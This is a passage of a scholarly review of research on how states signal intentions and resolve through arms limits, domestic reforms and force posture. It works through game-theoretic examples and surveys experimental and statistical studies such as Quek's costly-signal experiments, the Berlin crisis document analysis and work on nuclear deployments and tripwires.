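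The naval agreements of 1922 illustrate these tests. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Without fortified bases, an American fleet would have found it much harder to attack Japan, and Japan, with its smaller navy, could hope to win only near its home islands. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The Americans refused to discuss limits on their defences in Hawaii, arguing that these posed no threat to Japan, and on the first test they were right. Their promise not to fortify the other islands looks weaker on the last test, because some American officials and officers wanted to abandon the Philippines anyway. The arrangement also lasted only as long as the aims behind it. By 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East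 Indies, and American forces in the Philippines stood in the way.

### Too small to persuade, too large to risk

These tests can conflict, because the moves that would hurt an aggressor most are often those that would leave a peaceful state most exposed. Montgomery (2006) makes this his main objection to the optimists in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, and adds that the conditions they consider most favourable do not help.

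Those conditions are that offence and defence look different and that defenders have the advantage. But if defenders have a large advantage, aggressors too will hold mostly defensive forces. Tanks would be of little use to them, so their loss from scrapping them might fall from 8 to 3, and an aggressor would gain 2 by imitating a peaceful state. To distinguish itself from aggressors, a peaceful state would have to give up so much that it endangered its own defence. If attackers have the advantage, the peaceful state needs its tanks to survive, as in the earlier case where its loss rose to 6. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offence and defence are distinct and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race and with force cuts by two Soviet leaders, Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

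Kydd offered a possible way out in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. States can begin with a limited step, and he argued that a step of the right size exists in principle for any level of initial trust. The treaty example shows why. Suppose the two sides first try a smaller version and move on to the full treaty only if both have kept it. An aggressor gains 5 by cheating a partner that trusts it, gains only 3 if both sides keep the treaty, and loses 5 if the other side cheats on it.

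If each side thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is peaceful, a peaceful state will accept a trial up to 75 per cent of the size of the full treaty. It will take part even though it thinks the other side is probably an aggressor, because a successful trial leads to the full treaty. An aggressor will keep to a trial smaller than about 37 per cent in order to cheat later, but will cheat at once on a larger one. A trial between these two sizes therefore exposes aggressors.

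The range of suitable sizes shrinks quickly as trust falls. At 10 per cent trust, the trial has to be between about 10.6 and 12.5 per cent of the full treaty, too narrow a range for negotiators to hit with confidence. And if cheating a trusting partner is worth 7.5 to an aggressor instead of 5, no size is suitable, because the aggressor would behave well in any trial smaller than about 15 per cent of the treaty, while a peaceful state would refuse any trial larger than 12.5 per cent. Kydd's condition rules out this case, since the untrustworthy state is more willing to take a risk than the peaceful one. Even where a suitable size exists, a rival may not notice a small step, because armies move and retire equipment all the time.

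Montgomery's argument is weaker against partial reassurance, which a move can provide even if some aggressors would copy it. In the treaty example, the rival needs to be only 50 per cent sure that the state is not an aggressor. Starting from 40 per cent, it reaches that level if no more than two aggressors in three would copy the move. The confidence it needs rises with the loss it would suffer if cheated. If that loss were 45 instead of 5, the rival would need to be 90 per cent sure, and it could tolerate imitation by only about 7 aggressors in 100. Austria in the early nineteenth century, with strong powers on its borders, was closer to the second case than Britain was. A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack is closer to the first, because it can still retaliate if its rival deceives it about tanks.

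### Aims that stay hidden or change

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Sebastian Rosato argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it plans to do. He gave his reasons in a 2015 policy brief for the journal *International Security*, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they have reason to keep them secret and lie about them. Great powers rarely make genuine arms cuts, because doing so may leave them vulnerable and suggest a lack of resolve. They also have several missions, so they need a mixture of weapons and cannot choose defensive ones just to send a message.

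He cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 as proof that states could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis drew a different lesson from the interwar conferences, where most nations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to a state planning an attack. The two accounts are compatible, because delegates who recognised the extreme cases could still fail to agree on the general rule that a treaty needs. A single state that wants to reassure a neighbour can rely on the extreme cases.

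Rosato points out that arms cuts are rare, but this does not mean rivals would ignore one. In the scrapping example, nobody scraps when a peaceful state would lose 6 or more by doing so, which is consistent with how few cuts there have been. If every government cut its arms, rivals could learn nothing about intent from a cut. Because cuts are rare, though, a state waiting for this kind of evidence may wait a long time.

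He also separates goals from intentions. A state that wants only security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals, which is a good reason not to identify peaceful states by their motives, as Glaser's terms might lead readers to do. The distinction weakens the tests less, because a frightened state that plans a preventive war needs its tanks as much as a greedy one does and would also lose 8 by scrapping them.

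Rosato's hardest objection to answer, which Jervis shares, is that intentions change. Shifts in power or technology, perhaps including a lead in AI, may make even the same leaders reconsider. Suppose 1 in 20 peaceful governments turned aggressive each year and none turned back. A rival that was 73 per cent sure a government was peaceful after it gave up its tanks would be only about 44 per cent sure ten years later, which is too little for the treaty. Yoder has a related worry that rising states may cooperate while they are weak and have few alternatives, then behave differently once they are strong.

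The time a state needs to reverse a move partly answers Rosato's pessimism. If the state needs three years to rebuild its tank force and its rival would notice within a few months, the rival can wait and watch the factories, and does not have to know what some future government will want. Rosato's pessimism still seems justified for any move that the state can undo faster than its rival can respond.

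The two sides also apply different standards of proof. Rosato asks whether great powers can be confident about each other's intentions, and the answer may well be no. Kydd's states only have to decide whether cooperation is worth the risk, and in the treaty example they cooperate despite believing they have a 27 per cent chance of facing an aggressor. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) debated Rosato directly in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* but did not settle the dispute. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, maintains that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, so agreements such as that of 1922 have to count as exceptions.

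### Reforms at home

If arms cuts are too risky for states that deeply distrust each other, a government may do better to start with a step its rival cannot exploit. Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, argue that domestic policies are often more useful than foreign policy moves for reassuring a rival. A government that frees its political prisoners or opens its economy gets most of the benefits whatever its rival does, while one that scraps its tanks may regret it if its rival keeps its own.

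Their model starts from Kydd's two rounds and adds a measure of how much of the opening move's value does not depend on the rival's response. With the payoffs of the treaty example, if more than half of a reform's value is independent of the rival, a peaceful state will go ahead with it even if it is certain that the rival will exploit it. This holds however large the reform is, so the state does not have to find a step of exactly the right size. An aggressor also loses its best excuse for refusing, which is that it fears being cheated. That fear could explain why it keeps its tanks, but it hardly explains why it keeps a physicist in internal exile.

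In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev released Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. McManus and her coauthors argue that this and later reforms, including greater freedom of speech and easier emigration for Soviet Jews, built the trust that made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. They say earlier arms control proposals made little progress because American officials believed that the Soviet Union had broken earlier agreements.

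Reforms can reassure without being liberal. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent. Washington withheld recognition, and Park's government suppressed communists and pushed through economic changes knowing that the United States would not yet respond. By October the American ambassador reported that the new regime offered much hope, and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

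These two cases illustrate the model but are not a hard test of it, because they were chosen to fit its conditions and South Korea was a dependent ally with strong reasons to please Washington. Rosato would also object to the premise that domestic policy reveals much about foreign policy. He notes that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. In his chapter *The End of the Cold War*, he concludes that neither Washington nor Moscow came close to trusting the other even in the last two years of the rivalry, and that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to.

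McManus and her coauthors accept that domestic aims are less closely tied to foreign aims than tanks are to invasion, and that the strength of the tie varies with the observer. A reform also leaves the state's tanks in place, so a rival that is wrongly reassured faces an aggressor at full strength. They therefore see reforms and arms cuts as working together. Suppose every peaceful state would make a reform and half of all aggressors would imitate it. A rival that was 40 per cent confident that the state was peaceful would become 57 per cent confident on seeing the reform, and 84 per cent confident if the state then scrapped its tanks on the terms described earlier. The second step assumes that an aggressor willing to fake the reform is no more likely than any other to fake the scrapping. That may be too hopeful, because a government that frees dissidents to obtain foreign loans might also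 scrap some of its tanks for the same reason.

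## Experiments with players, voters and officials

The models assume that a rival works out which states would have accepted the burden of mobilising or the loss of a scrapped tank. Real people may not reason this way. Experiments can test whether they do, because the experimenter decides beforehand who is resolute and who is bluffing.

### Paying a price that the other side ignores

Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. According to his later *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, they included games played for real rewards, some over the internet and some in a laboratory with players from MIT. Quek randomly assigned senders high or low resolve and compared threats that cost the sender nothing with threats that cost 2. He chose the payoffs so that, if everyone reasoned as the models assume, only resolute senders would pay and receivers could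 identify them.

Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since those with high resolve were more likely to pay. Contrary to what senders expected, receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Among players who received a free threat, 51 per cent gave way online and 56 per cent in the laboratory.

A government could easily make the same mistake as the resolute senders. It knows what a deployment cost and what it gave up to fund it, but the other side sees only that some troops have arrived and has to judge whether a bluffer would have sent them.

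The games do not show whether the receivers missed the inference or drew it and took the risk anyway. The receivers were also strangers playing for modest rewards, while a general staff employs people to study a rival's costs full time. The price was only 2 on a scale that runs to 10, and receivers might have noticed a larger one.

### How large a cost has to be

In December 2017 Quek tested this with a survey of 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z left a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost for X of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

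Each respondent read about only one of Quek's four kinds of cost, which made twelve groups of about 140 people. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing a gain at least that large if the cost made no difference.

| Kind of cost | Score at a cost of 0 | Score at a cost of 2 | Score at a cost of 10 | Gain from 0 to 10 | Chance of such a gain by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 | Below 0.001 |
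| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 | 0.035 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 | 0.147 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 | Below 0.001 |

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek concludes that every kind of cost can make a threat more credible when the cost is high. The data support this well for sunk and reducible costs. The support is weaker for tied hands, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about once in 28 tries, and Quek made a dozen comparisons. The claim overstates the evidence for installment costs, since a high-cost installment threat was clearly more credible than a low-cost one but not than a costless one. Quek suggests that people give less weight to future payments or doubt that the state will keep making them. That may be so, but at a cost of 10 the installment threat was about as credible as the sunk-cost one, and its gain looks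 small partly because it started from a higher level of credibility.

Scores at zero cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although a threat that costs nothing should be equally believable whichever kind of cost it lacks. The wording alone therefore shifted answers by 1.34 points, more than a cost of 10 added for three of the four kinds. People in the tied-hands group read that X's cost would be 0 if it carried out its threat, and some may have taken this to mean the war would be free.

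The same problem affects Quek's most striking result, that reducible costs help even when they are low. A cost of 2 raised the score from 3.11 to 4.04, an improvement far too large to be due to chance, but the tied-hands threat scored 4.45 with no cost. Quek also tested reducible costs in their strongest form, with X recovering the whole payment by fighting. A country that builds bomb shelters would recover only part of what it spent.

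At a cost of 10, the four scores fall into two pairs, depending on whether the threat changes X's incentive to fight. If X has spent 10 and can recover it only by fighting, fighting becomes 10 more attractive relative to backing down. A penalty of 10 for backing down has the same effect, and these two threats scored 4.95 and 4.91. Sunk and installment costs don't change that incentive, and they scored 4.27 and 4.35. Respondents may have judged X more by its incentives than by what its willingness to bear the cost revealed about it. The problems with the wording make this explanation tentative, but it fits Slantchev's point that troops persuade because they can fight.

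Low-cost signals did not help with the other three kinds of cost, and may have done harm, since all three scores were lower at a cost of 2 than at 0. None of the drops is statistically significant, and chance alone would produce three drops out of three one time in eight. But Fearon's work gives a reason to expect them. He conjectured that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because the observer sees that the state could have done more and chose not to. Quek's respondents knew that the scale went up to 10. A general staff usually has a rough idea of what its neighbour could have sent, so it may also see a token battalion as a sign of weak resolve.

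In one respect the survey made the receiver's task much easier than it is in reality, because respondents learned the signal's cost as a number. The staff on the riverbank would see some lorries leaving a depot and would have to work out the cost of the move themselves. Quek removed countries' names and histories to separate kinds of cost that real signals mix together, so his results describe how people reason about a cost they already know.

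### Threats made only of words

Among Quek's respondents in the sunk-cost group, 54 per cent found a threat with no sunk cost credible, close to the share of players who had given way to one in his games. He notes that this agrees with Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter's 2011 experiment on whether cheap talk can deter. People seem to start from the belief that a state which threatens war may well mean it, although on the strict argument a rival should learn nothing from such a threat.

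Everyone in Quek's survey read about a threat, so these figures do not measure how much the threat itself added. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) measured this in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 American adults to imagine a dispute in 2035 between the United States and Country A over an American base in a neighbouring country. In half the cases A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and in the other half he made no threat. The share of respondents who thought an attack likely was 21.8 percentage points higher after a threat when A was a democracy, and 23.7 points higher when it was a dictatorship.

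Country A then did nothing, and the researchers asked whether its people would approve of how their leader had handled the matter. The question tested whether others recognize that a leader would suffer at home for backing down, as most work on audience costs assumes. The prospect of that penalty can help a leader persuade a rival only if the rival knows about it. Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 points lower when the leader had made a threat and dropped it than when he had never made one. They expected a similar fall for dictators (30.0 points) and elected leaders (27.1 points), although many scholars have argued that democracies have an advantage in making credible threats because their voters can remove a leader.

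The two results do not quite prove that audience costs made the threat believable. A public threat commits a leader, but it also reveals what he wants, and that information alone could have led respondents who knew nothing about A to raise their estimates. The researchers also asked respondents directly about the mood of A's people. Nobody prompted Khrushchev to think about Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and historians have found little sign that he took it seriously.

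Takei and colleagues contrast their findings with Quek's games, in which receivers did not respond to sunk costs as senders intended. Perhaps people understand a leader's fear of embarrassment more readily than the logic of sunk costs. But the tasks also differed, because Quek's receivers had to decide whether to give way, while Takei's respondents only gave an opinion.

### Members of the Knesset

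Most of these participants were members of the public, not the officials who interpret a rival's troop movements. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, therefore ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, as well as with the public. Both groups judged a state more resolute when it had either sunk costs or tied its hands.

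The best reason to think that results from ordinary respondents carry over to politicians is a related study, by the same three scholars, of how observers judge resolve. Its findings from an American public sample largely held among Knesset members. Takei and colleagues, who cite the study, caution that experiments with officials usually have few participants and so can miss small effects.

How credible the legislators found a signal varied considerably with their general outlook on foreign policy, and military or political experience did not explain the differences. A minister who has commanded a brigade may know better than a colleague what moving one involves, but on this evidence his outlook better predicts whether he will believe the signal. A deployment that persuades one cabinet could therefore fail to persuade its successor, even if both have the same intelligence reports and generals.

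In the river example, the staff interpreted the removal of the bridging equipment using a single pair of figures, one for peaceful states and one for aggressors. The Knesset results suggest that members of a real staff might use different pairs, and that the pair the staff acted on would depend on who was in charge.

### Withdrawals are harder to believe than mobilisations

*Quick on the Draw* points out that most experiments, like those above, have tested hostile signals, and that few have tested friendly ones or compared the two. The paper describes a survey experiment that used force posture to compare hostile and friendly signals in a representative sample of the American public.

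People took the mobilisation of even a small part of another state's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. *Quick on the Draw* attributes the difference to a negativity bias, a tendency to believe bad news about another state more readily than good news.

Some of the respondents' scepticism about withdrawals may be sensible, because a state can quickly reverse one. But a small mobilisation is also weak evidence of hostile intent, because a state may mobilise out of fear (the security dilemma), and respondents do not seem to have allowed for this.

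Caution may justify keeping the army ready after a neighbour withdraws, but it does not justify concluding that the withdrawal carried no information.

If officials share this bias, it weakens the case for posture as reassurance more than the case for posture as a threat. A state could add a division to its border, withdraw it a year later, and end up with a worse reputation than it started with. The experiment varied the share of the army that moved, so it does not show whether a more permanent step, such as destroying weapons under inspection, would have persuaded people.

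### Past restraint and broken pledges

A state can also ask its rival to judge it by its record. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argued in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that American threats often fail because the target does not believe that giving in will spare it. Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply in 2002 and 2003 if he thought Washington would remove him anyway. According to an account they cite, the American crossing of the 38th parallel in Korea in October 1950 convinced Mao that the United States was an aggressor, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint.

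In one survey experiment, a national sample of Americans read about a confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both that it would punish refusal and that it would stop if the United States complied. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible.

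A record of restraint made the assurances modestly more credible. According to Takei, a bad reputation lowered the credibility of China's assurances by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that powerful states need a record of restraint most, but the experiment did not show that the record's effect on credibility depended on a state's power. Powerful states may still need such a record more than others do, because people trust their promises less to begin with.

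Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, examined how a military build-up that departs from a state's earlier commitment affects belief in its future commitments. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments. Since everyone read about a build-up, any difference between the groups comes from the reminder of the pledge.

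For China, the reminder lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people inclined to believe its commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, though the fall in the share could be chance. The gap between the two countries is statistically significant on both measures.

Takei attributes this to the observers' loyalties. People tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and a friend's on its circumstances, and Americans may have seen a stronger Japan as good for their own security. Takei cites similar findings from Afghanistan, where violence by the foreign coalition substantially cut Afghans' support for it, while violence by the Taliban did much less to turn them against the Taliban.

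A pledge of peace is therefore not entirely cheap talk, because a state that promises restraint and then arms loses more credibility than one that arms without promising anything. The loss is greater for a rival than for an ally, which in principle makes a rival's pledge somewhat more informative. But respondents still wanted to cooperate with the offender on shared problems. If other governments think the same way, breaking a pledge largely damages a state's reputation, and a state that expects to gain a province would probably accept that.

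The respondents also had the advantage of being told that a commitment had lapsed. Governments seldom admit this about their own commitments, and a phrase as loose as "peaceful rise" leaves plenty of room to argue about whether a state has kept to it. It would be easier to tell when a state had broken a narrower promise, such as keeping bridging equipment a stated distance from the river.

Researchers agree less about whether a leader's own citizens punish him for breaking a promise of peace. Takei reviews two experiments in which Americans disapproved of a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, or who otherwise broke a commitment to peace. In 2023 Takei and Paolino tried to replicate one of them and did not find the effect. The penalty may depend on the time and the conflict, which would make it hard for a foreign government to rely on.

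### Whether the most suspicious observers discount signals most

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public that used the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a real example of a concession. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart. The researchers call this motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their existing outlook and find reasons to dismiss evidence that does not.

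This directly supports the idea that suspicious people discount reassurance most, but it comes from one agreement and one country's public. The other experiments do not settle the point. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found that a legislator's outlook mattered, which is compatible with the idea. In Takei's survey, a broken pledge had largely the same effect on people with different attitudes, but that experiment concerned bad news about a state, which suspicious people have no motive to resist. Quek's survey gave respondents nothing to be suspicious about.

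Differences in officials' initial beliefs are also a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Suppose three officials watch the neighbour move its bridging equipment inland, and all accept that 8 in 10 peaceful states would do this but only 2 in 10 aggressors. Before the move, they put the chance of an attack at 95, 50 and 10 per cent. Afterwards, they should put it at about 83, 20 and 3 per cent. The gap between the first two has grown from 45 points to 63, although they reasoned identically and neither was biased.

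If everyone reasoned the same way, however, undecided people would change their minds most and those who were already confident would change very little. Bias is therefore the better explanation if the Americans who changed their minds about Iran already trusted it, but if they were undecided, much of the polarisation could have come from ordinary reasoning.

The most suspicious official may also disagree about the figures. If she thinks that 6 in 10 aggressors would move the equipment as a trick, her estimate should fall only from 95 per cent to 93. Her estimate can change this little even if she takes the evidence seriously, because she expects most aggressors to make the same move. It would fall to about 32 per cent if the neighbour did something that peaceful states were as likely to do as move the equipment, but that she thought only 1 aggressor in 50 would copy.

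## Statistical studies of crises and alliances

Unlike the survey respondents, officials in real crises have something to lose if they misjudge a rival, and they leave records that researchers can study. Some studies count what officials wrote after a rival acted or spoke, while others count how often a threat worked or an ally came under attack.

### What moved the White House during the Berlin crisis

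From 1958 to 1963 the Soviet Union pressed the United States, Britain and France to leave West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside the Soviet bloc. Khrushchev set a six-month deadline in November 1958, dropped it the following spring, and issued a second ultimatum in June 1961. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used over 18,000 declassified documents from these years to test whether American officials responded more to Soviet deeds, private messages or public statements.

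Katagiri and Min used three sets of American documents to study Soviet signals over Berlin. State Department cables recorded what Soviet officials told American diplomats in private. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American agency that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases, supplied the public statements. White House papers recorded what American officials concluded. Katagiri and Min split these documents into nearly 37,000 passages of about 300 words and coded 1,909 by hand for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin. An algorithm learned which words went with those signs and rated the remaining passages.

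The study defined actions narrowly, as hostile military events, and identified 91 of them from 1,601 *New York Times* articles that used words such as "seize" or "raid". Eighty-one were halts or detentions of military convoys and transports, and seven were nuclear or missile tests. The others were a blockade, the shooting down of a plane and the building of the Berlin Wall. No category covers reinforcements, withdrawals or changes in readiness, so the study compares words with hostile acts more than with force posture.

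In an average week, the White House produced about 2.5 documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve. Katagiri and Min estimated how that number changed with one more action, or with one more threatening statement by a high-ranking Soviet official. The table gives the estimates from the April 2018 version of the paper, with standard errors in brackets. The article published that November reached the same conclusions.

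| One more in a given week | Coefficient, simpler model | Coefficient, main model | Immediate rise in concerned documents, main model | Long-run rise, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.274 (0.099) | 0.205 (0.066) | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Private statement | 0.140 (0.069) | 0.116 (0.027) | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Public statement | 0.068 (0.052) | 0.024 (0.067) | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Actions have the largest effect in both models, followed by private statements, while the effect of public statements is too small to distinguish from zero. In the simpler model, an extra action is associated with about 32 per cent more documents expressing concern in the same week (a coefficient of 0.274). The main model accounts for concern carrying over from one week to the next, and its estimate of the same-week increase is only about 6 per cent.

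Even the long-run figure of 14.9 per cent amounts to only one extra document for every two or three actions. On that estimate, the 91 actions together would account for roughly 34 of the 750 or so documents expressing concern in the whole period, so most of the White House's worry must have had other sources.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the errors in the main model's estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between actions and private statements about one time in five, and the same is true of the gap between private and public statements. The evidence for the order is stronger when statements by all Soviet sources are counted, with coefficients of 0.251 for actions, 0.040 for private statements and −0.017 for public ones. Controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president weaken it again.

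Actions may appear to have more effect than declarations partly because they generate paperwork. When a convoy is stopped, officials have to report it and recommend a response. Their memos would naturally mention access to Berlin and the use of force, the themes the algorithm learned to treat as signs of perceived resolve. An increase in such documents therefore shows that officials were paying attention, but may not show that they had changed their minds.

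One of the 91 actions, the building of the Berlin Wall, may have eased the crisis, although the study counts it as a sign of Soviet hostility and it surely looked like one at the time. According to an American cable of September 1962, Khrushchev told the West German ambassador that the Wall had solved his most important difficulty, the flow of refugees, and so let him delay a peace treaty with East Germany.

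### Why private messages did better than public ones

The finding on words fits poorly with the theory that leaders gain credibility by tying their hands in public, and better with theories of private diplomacy. Katagiri and Min, however, offer an explanation that has little to do with costly signaling. A public statement has to serve several audiences, including the speaker's own citizens and allies, so a foreign government has trouble picking out the part meant for it. Public statements by high-ranking Soviet officials did vary more in how threatening they were than private ones, and they were less threatening on average.

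American diplomats chose which private conversations to report to Washington by cable, while the broadcast service translated more than 10,000 Soviet items on Berlin alone. Some of the advantage of private messages may therefore come from the diplomats' judgement about what mattered.

Katagiri and Min argue that actions stand out because they are rare and vivid. But a vivid action can still mislead. On the night of 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Nixon administration put all American military commands on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Soviet leaders were perplexed. Many concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal, and others underestimated how serious the alert was. Like a speech, this change in force posture was ambiguous because Soviet leaders could think of several audiences it might have been meant for.

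### Nuclear weapons on an ally's soil

The Berlin study compares actions with statements that carry little risk for the speaker. Alliance treaties are a harder test for posture, because a government that signs one has more to lose by breaking its word. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether a nuclear power can protect an ally simply by announcing that it will, or must also station nuclear weapons on the ally's territory.

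They identified all 23 publicly known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a state stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and compared how often the hosts and other countries came under attack. The difference was statistically negligible. But having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack, and such alliances deterred far better than ordinary ones. In a summary for general readers, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, they conclude that "Words, in this case, are as good as deeds."

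A negligible difference does not prove that the weapons had no effect, because attacks are rare. Suppose the hosts would have suffered ten attacks over the period without the weapons, and the weapons prevented a quarter of them. The expected number would then be seven or eight. Chance would commonly move the total by three in either direction, so researchers could easily miss a benefit of that size. They would be much less likely to miss a large one, such as the weapons preventing nine attacks in ten.

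The finding is therefore evidence against claims that stationing nuclear weapons abroad has a large benefit. It is weaker evidence against a modest benefit, which might still matter to an ally that borders the rival.

### Ships, aircraft and tripwires

Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, found that compellent threats work better when the state making them also mobilises its forces. Compellent threats demand that a state do something or stop doing it, whereas deterrent threats warn it not to start. The finding concerns deployments in a crisis, which differ from weapons stored in an ally's bunkers for decades.

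They also tried to find out whether mobilising works by tying the leader's hands or by improving the state's position if fighting starts. Their evidence favours the second explanation, a better local balance of military power, which is consistent with Slantchev's model.

The kind of force may matter too. Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, examined 210 cases of compellence and found that threats backed by air signals were less likely to succeed than those backed by naval or land signals. She argues that sending aircraft shows a lack of resolve because it costs less than sending ships or soldiers, carries less political risk for the leader, does little to raise the danger of a clash, and barely changes the balance of power.

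Post's earlier master's thesis, *Strength in Signals* (2014), conflicts with her later article. It found that land, naval and air demonstrations were equally effective, that larger sunk costs made no difference, and that targets were more likely to comply when a hand-tying element was present. The later article deserves more weight because it passed peer review and used new data. Still, the conclusions about aircraft and hand-tying both changed within about ten years, which suggests that results in this field depend a good deal on how researchers sort the cases.

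*Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes how the United States kept thousands of troops on allied territory during the Cold War so that any large Soviet attack would inevitably involve it. Some strategists hope that even a few hundred troops, known as a tripwire, will have the same effect.

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast disputed the claim that small tripwire forces deter attacks. They argued that these forces are too weak to change the local balance of power or to stop an attacker from quickly seizing what it wants, and that the deaths of a few soldiers need not bring their government into the war.

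Whether a tripwire deters an attack depends on how much it raises the attacker's estimate of the chance that the ally's protector would fight. Suppose a border province is worth 10 to the attacker, which would lose 30 in a war with the protector. With only a treaty in place, the attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the protector would fight, so it expects to gain 4 by attacking. If a tripwire raises that chance to 30 per cent, the attacker still expects to gain 1, so it attacks. The tripwire deters only if it raises the chance above one in three.

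If the protector sent a force large enough to halve the attacker's chance of taking the province, the attacker would expect to lose 1 even if it still thought the chance of a wider war was only 20 per cent. A larger force can therefore deter without changing the attacker's view of the protector's resolve.

### Why actions beat words in one study and add little in another

One possible explanation for the clash is that a state can easily remove the forces it sends abroad. According to Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments*, more than twenty countries have hosted foreign nuclear weapons since 1945, but only five still did when they wrote. A rival may have discounted these deployments because most of them ended. Post's finding on aircraft fits this explanation.

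Her thesis fits it badly, though, since she found no difference between aircraft and soldiers. Ease of removal also matters less for deterrence than for reassurance, because a rival considering an attack this month has to deal with the weapons that are there now, even if they may be removed later.

A better explanation is that a formal alliance ties a government's hands, at least loosely, whereas the Soviet statements in the Berlin study were mostly routine broadcasts and conversations. Fuhrmann and Sechser call treaties words, but their result compares a sunk-cost signal with a hand-tying one, so it does not show that cheap talk works as well as posture.

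These studies also measure how much a deployment adds to a protector's credibility once a treaty exists, which may be little. Suppose 80 per cent of protectors that mean to fight would station weapons with an ally, and 40 per cent of those that are bluffing would do the same. A rival that was already 90 per cent sure the protector would fight should become 95 per cent sure when the weapons arrive, while one that was 50 per cent sure should become 67 per cent sure. The larger change is more likely to alter the rival's decision, and it would occur mainly where the protector had made no firm promise.

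The weapons may also have been meant to reassure allies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes nuclear sharing as an answer to the concerns of allies that have no nuclear weapons of their own. If that was the purpose, a deployment could succeed without preventing any attack. Governments may also seldom think of deployments as signals to a rival. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs when they send costly signals.

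The local balance of power best explains why the findings differ. Mobilised troops change the likely outcome of a fight more than aircraft that can fly home do. Nuclear bombs at an ally's airbase change it very little if the protector can already strike from submarines or its own territory. Fuhrmann and Sechser similarly say that an offshore deterrent would protect Europe just as well. The stopped convoys in Berlin also had a direct effect on the ground, because they showed that the other side could cut the city off.

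This explanation weakens the argument that posture reveals intent. If forces work because they improve the odds of winning, a rival may back down because it expects to lose, without having learned anything about the other side's aims.

### Which cases get into the data

All these comparisons can mislead because governments do not send forces at random. They may station weapons with the allies in most danger, which can hide a real benefit.

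Suppose a protector has 40 allies. Twenty are in dangerous regions and each face a 4 per cent risk of attack per year, and the other 20 are in quiet regions and each face a 1 per cent risk. The protector stations weapons with 15 of the endangered allies and 5 of the others, which halves the risk for each host. The hosts would then face an average risk of about 1.6 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent for the allies without weapons. A researcher comparing these averages would see almost no benefit from the weapons, even though they halved each host's risk.

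Researchers can adjust for the dangers they can measure, such as a history of disputes or a border with a rival, but not for what a government knew from its spies. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if a protector keeps its weapons out of places that an enemy might overrun.

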